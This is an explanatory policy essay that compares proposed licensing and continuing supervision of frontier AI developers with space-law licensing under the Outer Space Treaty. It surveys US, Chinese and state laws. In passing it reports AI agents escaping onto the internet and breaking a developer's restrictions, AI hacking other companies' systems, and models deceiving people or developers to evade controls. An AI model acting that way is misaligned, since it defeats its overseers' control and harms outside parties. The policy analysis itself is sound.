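# Continuing State Supervision of Private Frontier AI Developers, Modeled on Space Licensing

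## What space law asks of states, and why it is proposed for AI

Continuing state supervision of frontier AI developers is a proposal for governments to license the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, monitor them for as long as they operate, and answer to other countries for the companies' actions. The proposal is modeled on space law. Since 1967, the Outer Space Treaty has placed this kind of duty on states whose private companies launch rockets or run satellites, and some of those states have set up agencies, licenses and penalties to carry it out. No treaty places such a duty on states for AI.

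### Article VI, sentence by sentence

The duty comes from Article VI of the treaty, a three-sentence article that the United Nations (2002) reprinted in a collection of its space treaties.

Under the first, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The state must also ensure that they comply with the rest of the treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon, among other things. The treaty does not define "national activities", and lawyers still argue about what the term covers.

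The second sentence, which matters most for AI, requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private space activities by the appropriate state. Authorization is government permission, usually a license, that the operator (the private company that runs the rocket or satellite) needs before it may act. Continuing supervision is the state's duty to keep checking the operator afterward and to correct it if necessary. The article does not specify how often the state must check, what it must look at, or which public body should do the checking.

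Under the third sentence, an international organization that operates in space shares responsibility with the member states that have joined the treaty. This has little bearing on AI, where companies train the leading models.

Under general international law, as von der Dunk explains in *The Origins of Authorisation* (2011), a state is directly responsible only for acts that are in some sense its own. It is responsible for a private company's acts only if it failed to take due care, for instance by ignoring a danger it could have stopped. Article VI makes a state responsible for its companies' acts in space as if they were its own. If an American company's Moon lander broke the treaty, then on the usual reading the United States would have broken it, however careful its officials had been.

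Article VII also makes a state liable for damage that a space object does to another country or its people, if the state launched the object, paid someone else to launch it, or supplied the territory or facility for the launch. Under Article VIII, the state that registered the object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. Neither article makes an exception for an operator that has gone bankrupt.

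All of these are duties that states owe to one another. The treaty has no inspectorate and no license form, so each state has to write its own law to bind its own companies. Many have not. The arms-control group NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* page listed 116 ratifications when its updates stopped in April 2026, whereas Aoki, Jah and Hobe, in *Authorization of Space Activities*, put the number of countries with national space laws at about 25. (Most of the rest have little or no private space industry, so the gap is less alarming than it looks.)

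### How the compromise came about

In the early 1960s the two space powers disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to operate in space. The Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration of principles in 1962, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962). The draft's seventh paragraph reserved every kind of space activity "solely and exclusively" to states. The United States wanted to allow private enterprise.

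In the General Assembly declaration of December 13, 1963, the Soviet Union gave up its proposed ban on private companies in space. In return, the United States and its allies accepted that a state would have to authorize and supervise whatever a company did there, and answer for it. Kolosov (1997), in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, lists the ban among three Soviet proposals that were dropped from the declaration. The other two would have banned war propaganda from space and military reconnaissance by satellite.

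Kolosov had earlier written a Soviet monograph on space law with Gennady Zhukov, and a passage from it in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025) gives the Soviet reasoning. The Soviets considered it a country's internal affair whether to let companies into space, but they wanted other countries to be able to deal with its government rather than with businessmen.

The declaration was not binding. Three years later the negotiators turned most of it into a treaty. They had done the main bargaining over the content of Article VI in 1963, and the article now caused almost no dispute. The American draft of 1966 had no equivalent clause. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the American delegate accepted the Soviet wording and asked only to change "nongovernmental bodies corporate" to "nongovernmental entities". The Soviet delegate agreed, which ended debate on the first two sentences.

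The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017) calls the result an ingenious compromise. It was also an easy one to make, because neither side had a private launch industry to consult or hear complaints from. Von der Dunk points out that only a handful of governments could then afford to reach space, and that even the United States did not expect entrepreneurs to follow soon. The US law on communications satellites created a government-backed monopoly, the Comsat Corporation.

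States agreed to Article VI before they had a large private space industry to supervise. By 2025, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a rocket was launched somewhere in the world every 28 hours, and commercial providers accounted for 70% of launches. In AI, private companies already lead the field, so governments that wanted an equivalent of Article VI would have to negotiate it after a large industry has formed.

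### The space regulators

In the United States, three agencies do most of the licensing of private space activity:

- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reentries.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, and through those licenses it also sets rules on orbital debris, the dead satellites and fragments left circling the Earth.
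- The Commerce Department licenses remote sensing, which means private satellites that take images of the Earth.

Other countries divide the work differently. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority licenses both launches and satellite operators. In France, a government minister grants authorization after the national space agency, CNES, checks the technical file. In New Zealand, where one company, Rocket Lab, makes up most of the launch industry, the New Zealand Space Agency handles licensing.

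The FAA's space office has the longest record with private launches. Congress set it up in 1984 inside the Department of Transportation, and it moved to the FAA in 1995. Its duties, according to the FAA's *About the Office of Commercial Space Transportation*, include making sure the industry complies with the international obligations of the United States, including Article VI. Anyone launching from American soil needs a license from the office, as does any American launching from abroad.

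The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the rules exist to protect the public and its property, not to make the mission succeed. An operator may lose its rocket, provided that the pieces come down where they hurt nobody. The FAA tries to keep the danger to bystanders at a small fraction of what they already accept from things like road traffic, rather than eliminate it.

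The FAA's workload has grown quickly. It licensed about 676 launches and reentries between 1989 and fiscal year 2023, 316 of them in the last five years of that period. The rules also keep changing, so anyone who copies the American system for AI would be copying one that is still being revised. The US Department of Transportation's press release of November 5, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, announced three proposed rules that would loosen or clarify launch and reentry requirements, a hiring drive at the space office, and a larger overhaul planned for 2027.

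### From the first license to the failed company

A license has a life, and the comparison between space and AI is easiest to follow along it. There are four stages.

*Licensing* comes first. The supervisor, the public body that licenses and oversees a company, decides whether the company may act and on what conditions. One condition for an American launch is insurance. The FAA estimates the maximum probable loss, the largest damage it would reasonably expect the launch to cause, and the operator must show that it can cover claims up to that amount.

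*Inspection* takes place while the license is in force. The FAA may visit sites, examine facilities and open investigations. The word "continuing" in Article VI refers to this stage, and Moriba Jah, in his contribution to Aoki and colleagues, thinks governments are much worse at it than at authorization.

The FAA can also *sanction* operators. According to the Congressional Research Service, it may fine an operator up to $100,000 for a violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. It may also suspend or revoke the license if the operator substantially fails to comply, or if this is needed to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy.

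The last stage is the *handling of failed operators*. A satellite stays in orbit when its owner runs out of money, and the state remains liable to other countries for it. A failed AI developer would leave behind trained models, the computers that run them, and customers whose work depends on both. Somebody would have to decide who could buy the models and who would keep them secure in the meantime.

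### What frontier AI developers do before release

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable", so they have mostly used the amount of computation in training, and sometimes company size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and it imposes heavier duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

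Training begins with a run that can last months. Thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it predicts text well. The developer then trains the model further on tasks such as following instructions, writing software or operating a computer. Along the way, staff test it for dangerous abilities and check whether its safeguards hold. Finally, the developer releases the model, either through a product and a paid connection for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

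A company usually uses a model internally before releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the model is later released. Employees may have the model write the company's code, run its experiments or help train the next model. Some models are used this way for months before customers get access, and some are never sold.

Harm can therefore start well before release. A thief who copies the weights file has the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A model that can run programs and reach a network can damage computers inside or outside the company during training or a test, when its safeguards may be unfinished. An employee can misuse an internal version that lacks the filters the company would add for the public. More slowly, and in a way that is harder to observe, a model with a hidden flaw may pass the flaw on to a successor it helps to build.

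Most of the danger a rocket poses to the public begins at launch, although rockets can also explode on a test stand. A launch happens at a known place and time and is hard to hide, so the FAA can attach its license to it. AI development has no comparable single event, and a supervisor that waited for a model's release would start work months after the weights first existed.

### No Article VI for AI

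As of December 2026, no treaty makes states responsible for everything their AI companies do, or obliges states to authorize and continually supervise those companies. The closest is probably the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. It commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law as AI spreads, but it leaves them wide discretion over private companies and does not require anyone to hold a license. Some governments have passed their own AI laws, but they can repeal those laws without breaking a promise to any other country.

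The space model appeals to some people because it would provide two things that are missing. Other countries would have a government to hold to account when a developer's model did damage across a border, and that government would have a reason to keep supervising the developer after the first approval. There are three main views on whether this is a good idea.

Some people want states to take on the duty in full, licensing frontier developers and then supervising them continuously. Others would require developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside checks, but not to get permission to operate. A third group thinks voluntary review is enough, or existing law on matters such as negligence and fraud.

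People who hold these views disagree partly about values and partly about matters on which space regulators have a track record. One question is whether a duty of continuing supervision obliges a state to watch everything or only to take reasonable care. For AI, it is also unclear whether the license should cover the company, the training run, the model or its release, and when a change in the model should require a new license. Nor is it clear whether a supervisor could see what goes on inside a developer after granting the license, or whether it would suspend a company that its own government depends on. If a licensed developer collapses, somebody has to pay for the damage and take charge of the models. The supervisor would need expert staff, whom the developers also want to hire, and enough independence to overrule those developers. A developer that disliked its supervisor might also move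 to another country.

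## The case for licensing developers and supervising them continuously

Supporters of licensing want a frontier AI developer to convince a public body that it can work safely, both before it starts and for as long as it operates. The best-known American proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, which would require federal permission to build or sell advanced AI. Casar called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck" in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

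The argument for licensing goes roughly like this:

1. A frontier model could do severe damage, including to people in countries that had no say in how the developer built it.
2. Some of that damage could happen before release, so fines and lawsuits afterward would come too late.
3. The developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company, and it has commercial reasons to press on.
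4. The state should therefore make the developer prove its case before it acts, and should keep watching afterward, because models and their uses change.

The two requirements in this conclusion, authorization and continuing supervision, are also in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, although hardly any supporters of AI licensing cite the treaty.

### How well the argument holds up

The severity of the harm is still mostly a forecast. Sanders and Casar point to July 2026, when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. These incidents are good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model and that outsiders can suffer as a result, but much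 weaker evidence for the tens of millions of deaths that the two sponsors also warn of. They reason that AI could help to make bioweapons because it has already created new viruses. But in the best-known work of that kind, which researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford released in 2025, the viruses infect bacteria, not people.

A supervisor can act before a disaster. FAA rules cap expected public casualties at 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the agency applied limits of this kind through three and a half decades in which no licensed launch killed a bystander. But FAA engineers can estimate expected casualties from the rocket's planned path, the ways it might break up and the number of people underneath. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI model, so an AI supervisor would spend more time judging arguments than checking numbers.

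Because harm could cross borders, a state has reason to answer to other states. Licensing proposals usually leave out this half of Article VI. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but they do not propose that it compensate other countries for harm caused by American models.

The claim about timing has better support. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the thief could be a rival country. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August 2026 that the July incident began inside the company during a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule that applied only at release would cover neither the theft of an unreleased model nor an incident like the one in July.

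The threat of lawsuits can prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that this threat works badly if the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or if victims are unlikely to sue or to prove who hurt them. A catastrophe caused by AI would plausibly do that much damage, and the victims of an anonymous attacker using a stolen model would plausibly be unable to prove who was responsible. Neither problem applies to ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that costs a customer money, so the argument supports licensing to prevent very large or untraceable harms, but not everything a model might do wrong.

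Shavell's analysis poses a problem for the claim about information. On his account, a company that understands its risks better than the government does is better placed to choose the precautions, which favors liability. Supporters of licensing could reply that a license lets the state demand the information, and that developers know less than one might think. The sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, and Smith notes that even leading developers find new abilities and safety problems after deployment.

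I think this second reply is the better one, but it weakens the case for a license as well as supporting it. If nobody can reliably tell in advance what a model will do, a certificate based on tests before release is less useful than it looks. The case for continuing supervision is therefore stronger than the case for prior permission.

Requiring permission changes what happens by default. Under a reporting law (the approach of the FRONTIER Act), a developer may proceed unless the government finds a problem and acts on it. A license makes the developer wait until the government is satisfied, so official slowness or ignorance delays the model instead of letting it through. That is attractive if the worst outcome is irreversible, but it also delays useful models, including ones that would have done no harm.

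### Where the idea came from

Very little published work directly compares the supervision of AI developers with space licensing. Writers on AI governance have more often drawn comparisons with nuclear inspection, aviation regulation or drug approval.

In 2020, Verity Harding, a DeepMind researcher and Cambridge fellow, suggested that governments could learn from the Outer Space Treaty. Quartz reported that she admired the treaty for being short and for covering only what the powers could agree on at a dangerous time. Quartz contrasted the treaty's firm prohibitions with the vague AI principles of bodies such as the OECD. The lesson was about diplomacy and did not cover licensing companies.

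Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation objected that fixed rules for AI would probably be wrong or soon out of date, and wanted a standing body that could revise them. This objection applies less to Article VI than to most of the treaty, because Article VI leaves the detailed rules to national regulators, who can rewrite them as often as they like.

Licensing entered the American debate in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and that models spread quickly once they exist.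 The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with licensing as one way to enforce the standards. It was more cautious about requiring a license to develop a model than to deploy one.

A bipartisan framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released that September also called for licensing advanced models. In an example from Smith's January 2024 article, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith wanted the conditions to include protection against theft, repeated testing during training, and monitoring after deployment.

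None of this became law, and Altman's support did not last. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that by September 2026 Altman was again among the executives asking for more oversight, though more oversight does not necessarily mean licensing.

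Hawley returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Legisletter's *S. 2938* page lists one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. The bill would set up a federal testing program and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without complying with it. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the government would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and would study options as drastic as nationalization. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

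### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bill, H.R. 10538 in the House, goes further than any of these. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and set up a licensing system to follow the pause. Only the licensing system resembles space law, which has never banned rockets because of their power.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure the EU uses. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. If Congress were slow to fund the department, the pause would therefore last longer. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which is in effect a license.

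Under the charter, developers would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Between those two checks, a company could use the finished model internally. The bill seems to address this gap by letting the government inspect developers before a release. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a duty to give the head of the department access to all of a developer's digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers.

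The penalties are far heavier than the FAA's fines. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Wilkins adds that employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, also threatens companies with the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

The proposal's definitions are its weakest part. In the summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and models already on sale arguably do that. The introduced bill is somewhat narrower. According to Stan, its definition covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence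 precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Researchers have repeatedly caught existing models deceiving people in tests. Read literally, that clause could turn a licensing system for advanced AI into a ban on much of it, and a supervisor would have to decide which reading to enforce.

Some AI company employees support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Others who worry about superintelligence withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

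The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Its prospects improved when Democrats won the majority in the November 2026 elections. Wilkins names Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among those pushing it, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda on "day one". It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will agree. The bill also lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who opposes this kind of control, could then veto it.

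### China's approval rules

China already requires something close to prior approval. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, in practice treats this formal filing as permission to launch.

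The developer tests the model itself or hires an outside firm. It then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own tests and passes the file to the national office. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to commercial wrongdoing. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

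The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. The *Financial Times*, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), described officials visiting a company's office to question its model. One developer failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, asked other companies what they had done, and passed its second after months of work. Supervision continues after approval, at least intermittently. In June 2025 the regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 offending AI products in the first phase of a campaign.

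China's experience is decent evidence that a state can review hundreds of AI services before launch without destroying the industry. But the tests mostly check a model's outputs, especially on politics, so they provide little evidence that prior approval prevents catastrophes. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. They therefore would not cover a theft during training or an accident during internal deployment, the cases most important to the argument for licensing.

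### What a full duty would contain

A state that took on the whole duty would act at all four stages of a license. Before a large training run, it would examine the company's security, test plans and ability to pay for damage. While the license was in force, its inspectors would visit offices and data centers, test models in internal use, and receive prompt reports of accidents. To punish violations, the state would need powers like the FAA's. It would also need a plan, agreed with each company in advance, for what would happen to the model weights and essential services if the company collapsed. The Sanders and Casar bill covers much of the licensing, inspection and punishment, but its sponsors' summary includes no plan for a bankrupt developer.

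### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

A common objection is that licensing protects the firms it is supposed to restrain. Lawyers, auditors and security staff take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's, and established companies can help write rules that suit how they already work. Smith, who favors considering licensing, accepts that overly broad or complicated rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies". Altman added to this suspicion when he asked for a licensing agency in 2023, because OpenAI then led the market.

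Supporters reply that a license would apply only above a high threshold, where training already costs so much that compliance adds little. The strength of this reply depends on where the threshold is set. The Sanders and Casar threshold is 10^25 operations, which would take about seven million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, so the objection has some force. Computing at California's threshold would cost ten times as much, and the state's revenue test gives smaller companies further relief.

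Experience elsewhere offers some reassurance that licensing need not shut out small companies. SpaceX was a startup when it applied for its first launch licenses, and it went on to take most of the American launch market from older companies under the same regulator. In China, small AI developers have passed the approval process, as have large ones such as Baidu and Alibaba. Neither case is conclusive, because launch licenses did not come with a pause on new rockets, and the Chinese tests are less demanding than a serious examination of dangerous abilities would be.

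A supervisor could reduce the problem by basing fees on revenue, publishing model applications that newcomers can copy, and testing small companies' models at public expense. Some supporters might even accept a more concentrated industry because five developers are easier to inspect than fifty, though the supervisor would then depend more on each one. Wilkins reports that the head of the proposed department could adjust the threshold as the technology advances. Raising it as computing gets cheaper would keep small companies exempt from licensing, but would also exempt models as capable as those that needed a license a few years earlier.

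## The case for public reporting and outside checks, without a license

Many people who accept that frontier AI could do severe damage still do not want a government to decide who may build it. They would make developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside checks, but leave them free to train and release models without permission. Western lawmakers have so far favored this approach over licensing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and the European Union's rules for the largest models are similar.

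### Evidence before rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that AI law should start by producing evidence, which lawmakers could then use to write better rules. The report describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government acting now may lock in precautions that do not work, but a government that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because developers hold much of the expertise, the report proposes that the law trust them to design their own precautions, require them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and empower public bodies to verify their claims.

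On the Carnegie view, a license is premature because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do. Without anything like the FAA's casualty limit, an AI licensing office that opened tomorrow would approve or refuse models partly on guesswork. Supporters of licensing start from the same unpredictability but conclude that developers should have to ask permission first.

The evidence-first approach assumes that warnings will come before a catastrophe and that somebody will record them. The first assumption has held so far. Ziosi and colleagues point to models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, serious incidents that a government can still learn from. Whether somebody records the warnings depends on what the law requires companies to report.

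### What California requires

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, was stricter, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report outlined the "trust but verify" approach. The legislature turned much of that report into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

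SB 53 first requires large developers to write and publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it decides whether to use a model internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model could do this by helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

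The company must then follow its plan. It may change the plan, but it has to publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons.

Every developer above the computing threshold must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. Developers do not have to wait for an official to read the report before releasing the model.

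Developers give other information to the state in confidence. About every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the same office within 15 days. If the incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

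The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a company fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own plan. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

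The law's definition of an incident is oddly narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. No injuries have been reported from the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, so it would have to qualify under a separate heading. That heading covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether the escape fits. Because the law is meant to gather evidence, it should require developers to report stolen weights before anyone gets hurt.

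SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification, since it does not require outside audits or on-site inspections of developers. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step, but say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation of developers and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The act follows California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and it requires large developers to register with a dedicated office it creates in the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. Its main addition is a yearly audit of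 large developers by an outside firm, which neither California nor New York requires.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want to replace this growing collection with one national law. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adopts much of SB 53 and adds much more checking. A draft they released in June would have put the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, in charge, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill instead gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and receive the companies' reports.

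The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training that modifies the model. It divides developers into three tiers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
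| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

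The bill treats any theft of weights and any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone. It would therefore give the government early warning that California's definition does not provide.

The registration duty resembles a license in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current statement and paying a fee. The penalty for going ahead anyway is $10,000 a day. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill does not let the Under Secretary refuse to register a company on safety grounds.

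### Licensing the checkers

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass. For very large developers, the bill adds an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that judges whether the plan and the company's other precautions are good enough.

An IVO needs a license from the Under Secretary. To get one, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, methods and staff qualifications. A very large developer then hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and employees. At least every six months, the IVO sends the developer and the Under Secretary a report that lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.

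The company has 14 days to describe what it will do in response, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the report's key findings, including the IVO's opinion on the response. If the IVO concludes that a model has an ability that undermines an earlier favorable finding, it must file a new report within seven days.

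The bill licenses the IVOs that check developers, but not the developers themselves. If an IVO approves models that turn out to lack adequate protection, it must lose its license, unless it had warned the developer and the developer failed to act. But victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

An IVO must judge a developer's precautions acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FAA, by contrast, limits the danger a launch poses to bystanders and does not raise that limit for a valuable satellite. Read literally, the AI standard would allow a model to carry a considerable risk of mass death if the expected medical progress were great enough. An IVO would have to estimate both the risk and the benefits, which developers readily promote.

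The bill also has an enforcement gap. A very large developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not answering its report. The bill sets no comparable penalty for a developer that replies on time but declines to carry out the IVO's recommendations.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Anyone who violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison. This power is stronger than anything in SB 53, but the Secretary cannot use it against a company merely because its precautions are inadequate.

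Supporters think private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for drawing on specialists instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), wants a competitive market in which verifiers are free to improve their methods. But developers choose their own verifiers, so verifiers might compete by being lenient.

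The bill tries to keep verifiers independent through conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing a license, and an annual report on their independence by Congress's auditors. These safeguards may not be enough in a field with so few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports.

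### State laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this preemption clause is aimed at. States could still protect children, apply their general consumer and criminal laws, and set rules for their own use of AI. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers for violating the federal law.

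The June draft would have preempted state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's preemption has no end date, so if a future Commerce Department lost interest, the states could not step in with their own rules. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

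Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

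### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary system related to IVOs, in which developers could submit to private bodies that the government would authorize and oversee. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, among other places, and has since joined OpenAI.

Under the proposal, a private body would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when its customers misused its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud someone, the victim could still sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection law.

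A developer that stopped meeting the standard could lose its certificate and the protection that came with it. The government could also withdraw a private body's authorization, and the developers it had certified would then lose their protection too, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball wanted several private bodies to compete because he doubted that a central regulator could adapt fast enough and nobody yet knows which approach to oversight works best.

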